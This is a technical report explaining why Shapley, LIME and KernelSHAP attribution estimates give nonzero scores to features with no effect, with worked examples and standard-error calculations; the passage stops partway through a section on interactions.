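# Sampling noise in Shapley and LIME explanations: why features with no effect get nonzero scores

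## What does an influence score measure, and when should it be zero?

An influence score, also called an attribution, is a signed number that an explanation method assigns to one input feature to show how far it pushed a particular prediction up or down, relative to some reference. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 12% risk of default for one applicant and 8% for the average applicant. An explanation might divide the four-percentage-point difference among income, age and existing debt, with some scores positive and others negative. Two common ways to compute these scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small linear model around the input.

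Software usually estimates both kinds of score from random samples, so a feature whose exact score is zero can come out slightly positive on one run and slightly negative on the next. *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) reports this effect for a simple linear function. To judge such a result, one needs to know the exact score and why it is zero.

### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

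Take a model $f$, which turns a row of $n$ feature values into a number, and an input $x$. To find out what a feature contributes, one would like to run the model without it, but most models cannot run with a value missing. The usual way round this is to borrow a value from background data, a set of rows that often comes from the training set. A coalition is a set $S$ of features that keep their values from $x$ while background rows supply all the others. The value function $v$ gives the model's expected output for each coalition:

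$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

$x_S$ stands for the values kept from the input and $X_{\bar S}$ for the borrowed ones. When the coalition has no features, $v$ is the average prediction over the background data, and when it has all of them, $v$ is $f(x)$.

A marginal contribution is the change in $v$ when one feature joins a coalition. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* illustrates it with an apartment of 50 square metres on the second floor, near a park, where the landlord bans cats. The model predicts a price of €300,000, against an average of €310,000. To measure the effect of adding the cat ban to a coalition of the park and the floor area, the chapter takes the floor level from a randomly drawn apartment, the donor. The model then predicts €310,000 with the cat ban and €320,000 with the donor's cat policy, a difference of −€10,000. This difference depends on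 the donor, so the marginal contribution is the average over many donors.

A feature has a different marginal contribution for each coalition that it can join. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players, is a weighted average of them all:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

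$N$ is the set of all features. If we add the features one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. So the Shapley value is the average change from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders.

Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions together. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction (efficiency), features that contribute equally must score equally (symmetry), and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the separate scores (additivity). The fourth condition, the dummy axiom, requires feature $i$ to score zero if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$.

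Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, work through a case with two features. The model computes "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" on binary values, the input is (1, 1), and the background gives all four combinations equal weight. With nothing known, the expected output is 3/4. Once either value is known to be 1, the output is certain to be 1. Both weights in the formula are 1/2 when $n = 2$, so

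$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same by symmetry. Together they account for the quarter by which the prediction exceeds its average. Earlier methods masked one feature at a time and kept everything else in place. On this input they gave both features zero, since the output stays at 1 whichever one is masked. That zero is an artefact of looking at a single coalition, and no amount of extra computation would repair it.

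### LIME

LIME computes its scores by regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many perturbed copies of the input by switching off random subsets of its components, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the original model on each copy and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, giving more weight to copies closer to $x$ and limiting how many features the linear model may use. This linear model is called the surrogate, and its coefficients are the influence scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the surrogate has the same additive form as a Shapley explanation, but that LIME's heuristically chosen weights do not in general reproduce the Shapley values. The two methods can therefore disagree about a feature even without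 sampling error.

### Influence and importance

For a linear model the Shapley value is short enough to derive by hand. Let $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. In $v(S)$, each feature inside the coalition contributes $w_jx_j$ and each feature outside it contributes its average, $w_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. When feature $i$ joins, its own term changes from the average to the actual value and every other term stays as it was. The marginal contribution is thus the same for all coalitions, and because the weights in the Shapley formula sum to one,

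$$\phi_i = w_i\left(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\right)$$

These scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction, $b + \sum_j w_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. (Lundberg and Lee print the base value as $b$ alone, which balances only if the weighted averages happen to sum to zero.)

One of Främling's test functions, $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, illustrates the consequence. If both features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each averages 0.5. At the input (0.7, 0.8), the exact scores are 0.06 and 0.21, which add up to the difference between the output of 0.77 and the average output of 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5), both scores are zero, even though moving the second feature from 0 to 1 would still shift the output by 0.7.

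Främling uses "importance" for that second quantity, how much the output can change when the feature changes. In a linear model, it is the feature's weight, which is the same for every input. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) illustrates the difference with a student's average grade. The credits for each course are its importance, and the grade measures how well the student did in it. Calculating the average doesn't involve influence, which requires a reference, such as the average grades of the other students in the year. Influence then describes which courses pulled this student above or below that reference.

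He distinguishes influence from importance for several reasons. Authors use "effect", "influence", "significance" and "importance" almost interchangeably, so readers may think a feature with a small influence hardly matters. An explanation by influence alone shows almost nothing for an input near the average, although the features may have large weights. Shapley values and LIME scores also have no fixed range, so readers have no scale for judging a value close to zero.

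Främling's own method measures the two separately. Contextual importance is the range of outputs that one feature can produce while the others stay fixed, as a share of the model's whole output range. Contextual utility is where the current output falls within the feature's range, from 0 for the least favourable output to 1 for the most favourable. Contextual influence is the difference between the utility and a neutral level, normally 0.5, multiplied by the importance and then rescaled. At (0.5, 0.5), the second feature in the example has importance 0.7 and utility 0.5, so its influence is zero.

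So even contextual influence needs a baseline, though a constant one that does not depend on a data set. A baseline makes sense because someone who asks why an applicant was refused usually wants to know what set this applicant apart from others. A feature with an ordinary value did not, so its score should be zero. But the score depends on which others are used for the comparison. *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts the sex of a male Adelie penguin. When he is compared with all penguins in the data, bill length contributes most towards "female". When he is compared only with other Adelies, the low probability of "female" is mainly due to body weight. The same chapter also warns that a positive score does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. In a linear model, a feature with a negative weight and a below-average value has a positive score,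 yet raising it lowers the output.

Främling's argument therefore rules out using influence as a measure of importance, but it gives no reason to think that an influence score of zero at an average value is a mistake.

### Three kinds of zero

A feature whose exact influence score is zero can be called a zero-effect feature. There are three ways to become one.

A feature is *unused* if changing its value never changes the model's output. For example, $x_2$ is unused in $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1$. Game theorists call the equivalent player a dummy or null player. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) lists a zero score for unused features among the natural requirements on an explanation, since anything else "would be very odd".

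A *feature at its reference value* affects the model, but its current value has the same effect as the average it is compared with. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, the input has $x_2 = 5$ and the background averages 5, then $x_2$ scores zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the corresponding axiom missingness, which requires a feature equal to its reference value to score zero. This is trivial when the reference is one fixed row, because replacing 5 with 5 changes nothing. With a set of background rows, the score can be zero even when the individual differences are not. If half the rows have $x_2 = 0$ and half have $x_2 = 10$, the differences are +5 and −5, which average to zero.

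In a nonlinear model, a feature can also get a nonzero score when its value equals its mean. Let $f(x_1) = x_1^2$ with background values −1, 0 and 1 in equal numbers. The input $x_1 = 0$ is exactly average, but its output is 0 and the average output is 2/3, so the score is −2/3. For the score to be zero, the feature's effect on the output must match its average effect.

A *cancelling feature* has positive and negative marginal contributions that average to zero. For example, suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, the background features are independent with averages of 0 and 1 respectively, and the input is (1, −1). When $x_1$ joins the empty coalition, the expected output rises from 0 to 1. When it joins after $x_2$, the expected output falls from 0 to −1. These two contributions have equal weight, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero, even though the model uses $x_1$ and the input's $x_1$ differs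 from the background average.

The dummy axiom depends only on the value function, so it applies both to an unused feature and, in the additive example above, to a feature at its reference value. An exact calculation gives both a score of zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, stress that although a feature that contributes nothing scores zero, a zero score does not prove that the feature contributes nothing. They discuss cancellation for Shapley values built on causal interventions, and they do not claim that it happens often, since they know of no evidence either way. An exact cancellation like the one above requires a coincidence of values, so near-cancellation is probably more common in practice.

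Whether an unused feature scores zero also depends on how $v$ treats absent features. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores, SHAP values, with a conditional expectation, which gives absent features values typical of rows that share the present ones. To make the calculation practical, they then assumed that features are independent, which reduces the conditional expectation to the background average. When features are dependent, the two rules differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Under the conditional rule, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the unused feature receives half of the difference between $x_1$ and its mean. This score is exact, so more samples would not remove it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that value functions of this sort easily fail the dummy condition when it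 is stated for the model alone, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional expectations can produce counterintuitive attributions. The background average avoids the problem, but it gives the model unrealistic combinations of values when features are correlated. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) calls this version "interventional". With it, an unused feature has an exact score of zero, so a nonzero estimate must come from the estimation.

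The effect of sampling on a zero-effect feature depends on the kind of feature. An unused feature leaves the output unchanged for every background row and every coalition, whereas the other two kinds reach zero only when positive and negative differences cancel. Saying in general that sampling gives zero-effect features nonzero scores confuses these cases.

### Why the scores come from samples

An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of every coalition, and there are $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, twenty give about a million, and thirty give more than a billion. Each value is an average over background rows, so explaining a single prediction from a model with twenty features and a hundred background rows would take roughly 100 million evaluations.

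Some models allow a shortcut. The linear formula above needs only the weights and the means, and Lundberg and Lee give a method for the maximum of several inputs whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs. No such shortcut exists for an arbitrary model, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from the version of the formula that averages over orders of arrival. They estimated that average from a random sample of orders, replacing absent features with random values. The number of draws used to estimate one score is its sample budget.

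LIME treats the model as a black box, so it can estimate the model's behaviour near $x$ only by running the model on perturbed inputs. There are again exponentially many of these, so LIME uses a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed inputs to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, and the explanation took under three seconds on a laptop. A second run with fresh perturbations fits the surrogate to different data, so the surrogate's coefficients can change even though the model and the input have not.

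## Why does sampling feature orders give a nonzero Shapley value?

Shapley scores estimated from random samples also change between runs. In 2022, Främling tested this on the linear function from the previous section, $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, using a regular grid over the unit square as background data. At the average input, (0.5, 0.5), both exact scores are zero, but the R package iml returned 0.007 for $x_1$ and −0.021 for $x_2$.

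Främling says this comes from sampling, which produces scores "normally distributed around zero". He gives the same reason for LIME, whose scores for this input were further from zero, but attributes the slight deviations in his own contextual influence to numerical imprecision. He also notes that the bar chart of these Shapley values looks like a successful explanation. The plotting software scales the axis to fit the scores, so a bar of 0.02 can look as long as a bar of 0.2 on another chart.

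A single run cannot show how much the scores vary. In 2023, Främling took a linear function of four features with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, again chose an input at the average of the data, and ran each method 50 times. The Shapley scores averaged 0.004, −0.001, −0.001 and 0.001, but individual scores varied so much that their signs changed at random from run to run. If each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, a second run has about a one-in-sixteen chance of repeating all four signs. Främling says this could be a serious problem in uses such as credit assessment.

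### How the sampler computes a score

*Shapley Values* sets out Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm for a single feature $j$. Each draw has four steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Pick a random row $z$ from the background data.
3. Build two inputs. In both, the features before $j$ in the order keep their values from $x$, and the features after $j$ take their values from $z$. The first input, $x_{+j}$, has the value of feature $j$ from $x$. The second, $x_{-j}$, has the value from $z$.
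4. Run the model on both inputs and subtract the second output from the first.

The estimated score is the average of $M$ such differences:

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[f\left(x^{(m)}_{+j}\right) - f\left(x^{(m)}_{-j}\right)\right]$$

The order is only used to choose a coalition, and the model still receives its columns in their usual positions. Random orders produce coalitions with the probabilities in the Shapley formula, and a random row replaces the average over the background data. The expected value of every difference is therefore the exact Shapley value, even when $M$ is 1. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe estimators of this type as unbiased but stochastic, meaning that they are correct on average but give a different result each time.

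Suppose one draw for Främling's two-feature example puts $x_2$ first and uses the background row (0.2, 0.9). When $x_2$ joins, $x_1$ still has its background value of 0.2, and the model's output changes from 0.69 for (0.2, 0.9) to 0.41 for (0.2, 0.5), a difference of −0.28. When $x_1$ joins, $x_2$ already has its input value of 0.5, and the output changes from 0.41 to 0.50 for (0.5, 0.5), a difference of 0.09.

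Neither difference is zero, although both exact scores are. The grid has 21 values per feature, so only one row in 21 has $x_2 = 0.5$, which gives $x_2$ a difference of zero. Rows with a lower $x_2$ give positive differences, and rows with a higher $x_2$ give negative ones. These differences cancel over the whole grid, but they rarely cancel exactly over a hundred random rows.

The source code of iml, published as *Prediction explanations with game theory*, uses the same order and the same row for all features within a draw. The differences from one draw then add up to $f(x) - f(z)$. In the example, −0.28 + 0.09 is −0.19, which is also 0.50 − 0.69. After $M$ draws, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the sampled rows. Främling's two scores add up to −0.014, while the exact scores add up to zero. His scores are correct for the slightly off-centre sample of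 background rows he drew. Given these scores, those rows must have averaged about 0.477 in $x_1$ and 0.530 in $x_2$, with an average output of 0.514.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of using the orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method draws separate orders for each feature, so a user can take more draws for the features whose differences vary most. The other method goes through each order once and scores every feature along the way. This halves the number of model runs, since the output after one feature joins is also the output before the next one does. The iml code also shares its orders across features, but it still runs the model on both inputs for every feature, so two features and 100 draws take 400 model runs. Främling's example is small enough to solve without sampling, since an exact calculation would have needed at most 1,764 runs, one for each combination of four coalitions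 and 441 grid points.

### The standard error for a linear model

Reversing the order in the example changes nothing. If $x_1$ joins first, the two inputs for $x_2$ are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), and the difference is again −0.28. In a linear model, all the other features contribute the same amount to both outputs, so

$$f(x_{+j}) - f(x_{-j}) = w_j\,(x_j - z_j)$$

for every order. The random orders therefore cause none of the error in Främling's example, and all of it comes from the random background rows. Averaging over $M$ draws gives

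$$\hat\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar z_j)$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the average of feature $j$ in the rows drawn. The average of $M$ independent draws has a standard deviation of $\mathrm{sd}(X_j)/\sqrt{M}$, so the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_j) = \frac{|w_j|\;\mathrm{sd}(X_j)}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Främling's grid runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and its 21 values have a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{(21^2-1)/12}$, or 0.303. With the package's default of $M = 100$ draws, the standard errors are 0.009 for $x_1$ and 0.021 for $x_2$. The published scores of 0.007 and −0.021 are about 0.8 and 1.0 standard errors from zero. Främling does not give this calculation, which uses his weights and grid. Two scores from one run cannot confirm a standard error, but they are the size the formula predicts.

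He does not state the number of draws for iml either, only that he ran all methods with default parameters. The default is 100 in the source code, on R Documentation's *Shapley* page, and in RDocumentation's entry for version 0.3.0, an early release. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) used version 0.10.1 for related experiments. Since the early release and the current documentation have the same default, it was very probably also 100 in the version used for the 2022 paper.

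The true error may be larger than the formula gives, because iml appears to take a random subsample of $M$ rows from the data before the first draw and then pick every background row from that subsample. The subsample's average differs from the full data's average, and picking rows from the subsample adds a second error of about the same size. Together, these errors would multiply the standard error by up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, raising it to at most 0.013 and 0.030. The published scores are compatible with these values too.

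The 50 runs from 2023 can be used to compare the two versions. The standard error of a 50-run average is a single run's standard error divided by $\sqrt{50}$. The table assumes 100 draws per run and the same grid spacing, which Främling used again.

| Feature | Weight | Standard error of the average, simple formula | Standard error of the average, with subsample | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
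| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0.0017 | 0.0024 | 0.004 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 | −0.001 |
| $x_3$ | 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 | −0.001 |
| $x_4$ | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |

Under the simple formula, the averages for $x_1$ and $x_4$ are more than two standard errors from zero, which would be rather unlikely with an unbiased estimator. With the subsample, no average is more than 1.7 standard errors from zero. This weakly favours the larger figure. The published averages have only three decimals, which matters a great deal for $x_4$. The 2023 paper mentions default parameters and a sample size that was the same for all methods, but does not state the number of draws.

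The standard error does not depend on $x_j$, so a linear model's scores are equally noisy for every input. Främling also explained the input (0.7, 0.8), where the package returned 0.065 and 0.208 instead of the exact scores, 0.06 and 0.21. These errors of 0.005 and 0.002 have the same cause as the ones at (0.5, 0.5), but they are hard to notice on a chart because the scores are much larger. At (0.5, 0.5), the average input, the exact scores are zero, so any nonzero score is entirely error.

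The standard error is also proportional to the weight, which Främling calls importance in the case of a linear model. Among features at their average values and with the same spread, the most important one therefore tends to get the largest spurious score in magnitude, but the sign is random. In his example, the score for $x_2$ was three times as large as the score for $x_1$, compared with a ratio of roughly 2.3 expected from the weights.

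For a linear model, replacing the background data with a single row containing the average of each feature removes the noise. Chen and colleagues note that this leaves the exact scores unchanged. In Främling's example, that row would be (0.5, 0.5), and every draw would give a difference of zero. For a nonlinear model, the output for the average row usually differs from the average output, so using that row would usually change the exact scores as well as the noise.

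### Why an unused feature scores exactly zero

Setting $w_j$ to zero in the formula gives a standard error of zero. The same result holds for an unused feature in any deterministic model, linear or not. The inputs $x_{+j}$ and $x_{-j}$ differ only in feature $j$, so a model that does not use feature $j$ produces the same output for both. The difference is therefore exactly zero in every draw, and so is the average, regardless of the number of samples.

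This way of computing a marginal contribution is called paired evaluation here. The random row and order can still make both outputs much too high or too low, but they affect both equally, so the subtraction removes the error. For the same reason, a medical trial might compare each patient's blood pressure before and after a treatment instead of comparing two groups of patients.

In a 2023 paper, Främling gives an example with real data. He trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on the Adult data set to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To measure each feature's importance across the data set, he averaged the absolute values of its Shapley scores for 500 randomly selected people. He repeated this 50 times and expressed the results as percentages of the total over all features. The result for the feature "race" was 0.0 ± 0.0.

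Averaging absolute values matters here because positive and negative scores cannot cancel out. If sampling had given some people a positive score for race and others a negative one, a plain average could still have been close to zero, but the average of the absolute values would have been above zero. Främling rounded the percentages to one decimal, so the individual scores may not all have been exactly zero, but any noise must have been less than 0.05% of the total importance. For comparison, "native country", which mattered very little to the model, scored 0.5 ± 0.1%.

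Främling's contextual importance for race was also 0.0 ± 0.0, which means that changing only a person's race did not noticeably change the prediction. This is probably because none of the trees used race, although the paper does not say so. The same table also reports permutation importance, which measures how much the model's errors increase after someone shuffles a feature's values. Race scores 7.6% on this measure, exactly the same as sex and native country, and no feature scores lower. This looks like the score a feature with no effect gets when the error after shuffling is divided by the error before, since the ratio is then one, not zero.

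His results for one person in the same data show why signed averages are less informative. Over 50 runs, the Shapley scores for race and weekly working hours both averaged 0.000, but the contextual importance of working hours for this person was 0.160, so the model clearly used that feature. Individual runs could have given working hours small positive and negative scores that averaged out, while race apparently scored zero in every run.

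A user of iml can see the difference after a single run, because the package returns the variance of the $M$ differences, named `phi.var`, along with the score. An unused feature has a variance of zero. For $x_2$ in Främling's linear example, the variance should be about 0.045, the square of 0.7 × 0.303. Dividing the variance by $M$ and taking the square root gives an estimate of the standard error that leaves out the extra error from the initial subsample. The package's bar chart does not show the variance, so a reader who sees only the chart cannot tell a noisy score from a precise one.

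Unused features can still take up computing time. Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect on the model to a ten-feature diabetes data set and compared several estimators. The added features slowed convergence towards the exact scores, but least for methods that assign more draws to features whose differences vary more. Chen and colleagues think these methods soon detect which features' estimates have settled and stop sampling them. This is consistent with paired evaluation, which gives an unused feature a difference of zero on every draw.

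### When the random orders do cause noise

If features interact, a feature's marginal contribution depends on which others have already joined, and then the choice of orders matters too.

The exclusive-or function is a simple example. It takes two binary features and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Take the input (1, 1) and a single background row, (0, 0). If $x_1$ joins first, the model's input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the output rises from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. If $x_1$ joins second, the input changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0, a contribution of −1. The two orders are equally likely, so the exact Shapley value is

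$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

Here $x_1$ is a cancelling feature, and so is $x_2$ by symmetry. There is only one background row, so all the randomness comes from the orders. Each draw is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation of a draw is 1 and the standard error of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{M}$. With $M = 100$ that is 0.1, or a tenth of the function's output range. The estimate is exactly zero only if 50 of the 100 orders put $x_1$ first, which happens in about 8% of runs.

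When both features are scored on the same sampled orders, as in iml, one gets +1 whenever the other gets −1, so their estimated scores are always equal and opposite. If 56 of 100 orders put $x_1$ first, the scores are 0.12 and −0.12. On a chart, $x_1$ would appear to raise the output and $x_2$ to lower it by the same amount, although the two features have identical roles in the function. The scores would still correctly sum to zero, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem.

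The cancellation that makes the exact score zero depends on both the input and the background data. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 were equally common in the background data, the average output would be 1/2, and each feature would have an exact score of −1/4.

With more than one background row, the random choice of row can add to the noise from the random feature order. In the previous section's example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, the features are independent with averages 0 and 1, and the input is (1, −1). The exact score of $x_1$ is zero. With (0, 1) as the only background row, each draw again gives +1 or −1, and the standard error at $M = 100$ is 0.10. If the background rows vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature, the variance of a single difference rises from 1 to 3 and the standard error rises to 0.17.

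Antithetic sampling, as Chen and colleagues call it, can reduce noise from the orders with little extra computation. After evaluating a coalition, the method also evaluates the opposite coalition, which contains all the other features that the first one left out. In the exclusive-or example, every contribution of +1 is then paired with a contribution of −1, so the estimate is exactly zero after a single pair. In a linear model, the second difference is identical to the first if both evaluations use the same background row, so the second evaluation doesn't help.

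Some authors call this technique "paired sampling", which is easy to confuse with paired evaluation. Paired sampling combines two coalitions to reduce the variance of a score. Paired evaluation runs the model with and without one feature on the same coalition and background row, which keeps an unused feature's score at zero.

### What happens if the two evaluations use different rows

A marginal contribution is the difference between two expected outputs, $v(S \cup \{j\})$ and $v(S)$. The estimate is unbiased even if the two evaluations are not paired and each output is estimated from its own random rows. But if the first evaluation uses a row $z$ and the second uses an unrelated row $z'$, the values of all the absent features change along with feature $j$, and their effects no longer cancel.

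Suppose we add a third feature to Främling's function that the model ignores, so that $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0x_3$. In a draw where $x_3$ joins first, separate rows give a difference of

$$0.3\,(z_1 - z'_1) + 0.7\,(z_2 - z'_2)$$

which has nothing to do with $x_3$ and is usually not zero. If $x_1$ or $x_2$ has already joined, its term drops out, because both inputs then have the same value for it. Each of the two joins before $x_3$ in half of the orders. A term such as $0.7(z_2 - z'_2)$ has twice the variance of $0.7z_2$, since it contains two independent draws, but it appears only half the time. On average, each used feature therefore adds $w_i^2\,\mathrm{sd}(X_i)^2$ to the variance of a difference.

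The same reasoning works for the features that the model does use. Feature $j$ itself contributes $w_j^2\,\mathrm{sd}(X_j)^2$, as it does with paired evaluation, and every other feature now adds its own share. With independent features, the standard error for every feature is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{separate rows}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{sd}(X_i)^2}{M}}$$

The subscript $j$ has disappeared from the right-hand side, so all features have the same standard error regardless of their weights. On Främling's grid with 100 draws:

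| Feature | Weight | Standard error, same row | Standard error, separate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| $x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| $x_3$ (unused) | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |

The most important feature is hardly affected, since most of the variance already came from it, but the unused feature goes from no noise to as much as the others. At the average input, where all three exact scores are zero, a reader could not tell from a chart which feature the model ignores. In a model with many influential features, the sum in the formula would be even larger, and an unused feature would pick up noise from all of them.

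Using separate coalitions for the two evaluations causes a similar problem, even if the background row is the same. Any feature in only one of the coalitions then changes value between the two inputs, and its effect is included in the score of feature $j$.

Chen and colleagues describe a common alternative to drawing rows one at a time, in which the software estimates each coalition's value by averaging over the same fixed set of background rows. An unused feature then doesn't change any of the averages, so its marginal contributions are zero, however small or unrepresentative the set is.

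## How can KernelSHAP score a feature the model never uses?

KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, can give an unused feature a nonzero score even with a fixed set of background rows. This happens because it fits one linear function to the values of many coalitions and uses the coefficients as scores, rather than averaging marginal contributions.

### The weighted fit

Lundberg and Lee found KernelSHAP by asking which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The fitted function predicts the value of a coalition $S$ by adding up the scores of its members:

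$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$$

Each feature thus adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. Few models behave like this, so the fit looks for the scores with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{S \subseteq N} \pi(S)\,\bigl(u(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

$|S|$ is the number of features in the coalition. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/10, and a coalition of five has 1/700. Lundberg and Lee explain that a regression can produce Shapley values because the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is the best least-squares estimate for a set of points.

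The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the fit has to match both values exactly. The base value $\phi_0$ must therefore equal the average prediction, $v(\varnothing)$, and the scores must add up to the prediction minus that average. Software can use these two equations to eliminate two unknowns, or it can replace the infinite weights with a large number such as one million, an option that Olsen and Jullum (2024) mention in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*.

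Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all $2^n$ coalitions returns exactly the Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, KernelSHAP uses the interventional value function by default, and under that function an unused feature's Shapley value is zero. A nonzero score must therefore come from fitting only some of the coalitions.

With many features, the software has to sample coalitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the software draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to $\pi(S)$, evaluates them, and runs an ordinary least-squares fit under the same two constraints. A coalition drawn three times counts three times in the fit. With ten features, about 39% of the draws contain either a single feature or all but one.

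### A three-feature example

The following example is original to this report and can be checked by hand. It has three features and a value function that is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, so feature 3 is unused. Features 1 and 2 have identical roles and share a total of 1, so the exact scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

With three features, $\pi(S)$ is 1/3 for all six coalitions between the empty one and the full one, so they count equally. The base value is 0 and the scores must add up to 1. Each coalition then gives one equation that a perfect fit would satisfy, and the sum constraint turns every one of these into an equation for a single score:

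| Coalition | Value | Equation for a perfect fit | Same equation, given the sum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | $\phi_1 = 0$ | $\phi_1 = 0$ |
| {2} | 0 | $\phi_2 = 0$ | $\phi_2 = 0$ |
| {3} | 0 | $\phi_3 = 0$ | $\phi_3 = 0$ |
| {1, 2} | 1 | $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$ | $\phi_3 = 0$ |
| {1, 3} | 0 | $\phi_1 + \phi_3 = 0$ | $\phi_2 = 1$ |
| {2, 3} | 0 | $\phi_2 + \phi_3 = 0$ | $\phi_1 = 1$ |

These equations contradict each other, since $\phi_1$ cannot be both 0 and 1. A least-squares fit to all six takes the midpoint for $\phi_1$ and for $\phi_2$ and sets $\phi_3$ to zero, which gives the exact scores.

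Now suppose that the sample contains only {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The equations are $\phi_1 = 0$, $\phi_2 = 0$ and $\phi_2 = 1$, and none of them includes $\phi_3$. The fit sets $\phi_1$ to 0, although the model depends on feature 1, and $\phi_2$ to 0.5. The scores must add up to 1, so the remaining 0.5 goes to feature 3, which the model never uses.

The regression is solved correctly. On these three coalitions, the fitted scores have a squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the exact scores. More precise arithmetic would give the same fitted scores.

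The sample contains direct evidence that feature 3 has no effect, because {1} and {1, 3} differ only in that feature and have the same value. Paired evaluation would subtract one value from the other and get zero. The regression uses {1} to estimate $\phi_1$ and {1, 3} to estimate $\phi_2$, and never takes the difference between them.

There are 20 ways to choose three different coalitions out of six:

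| Score of feature 3 | Number of samples | Coalitions in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | 2 | {1} and {2}, with {1, 3} or {2, 3} |
| +1/3 | 2 | {1} and {2}, with {3} or {1, 2} |
| 0 | 12 | all other combinations |
| −1/3 | 2 | {1, 3} and {2, 3}, with {3} or {1, 2} |
| −1/2 | 2 | {1, 3} and {2, 3}, with {1} or {2} |

The unused feature, feature 3, gets a positive score whenever the sample contains both {1} and {2}. Features 1 and 2 each appear alone with a value of 0, so the fit scores them too low and assigns part of the total to feature 3. When the sample contains both {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the fit scores features 1 and 2 too high, and feature 3's score has to be negative for the three scores to sum to 1.

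If all 20 samples are equally likely, the mean score of feature 3 is zero and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4/9 + 1)/20}$, or about 0.27. That is more than half the exact score of either used feature. Even among the 12 samples that give feature 3 a zero, only four return the exact scores (0.5, 0.5, 0). The other eight give all the credit to feature 1 or feature 2.

Repeated draws add variation. If the software draws {1} twice and {2} and {3} once each, feature 3 gets a score of 0.4 instead of 1/3.

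A larger sample makes the spurious scores smaller, though not necessarily rarer. With four different coalitions, the standard deviation falls to 0.16, but feature 3 now gets exactly zero in only 5 of the 15 possible samples. With five coalitions the standard deviation is 0.10, and with all six it is zero.

### Why interactions act as noise

The example has a general form. For any model with three features, one of them unused, we can measure the interaction between the other two as

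$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

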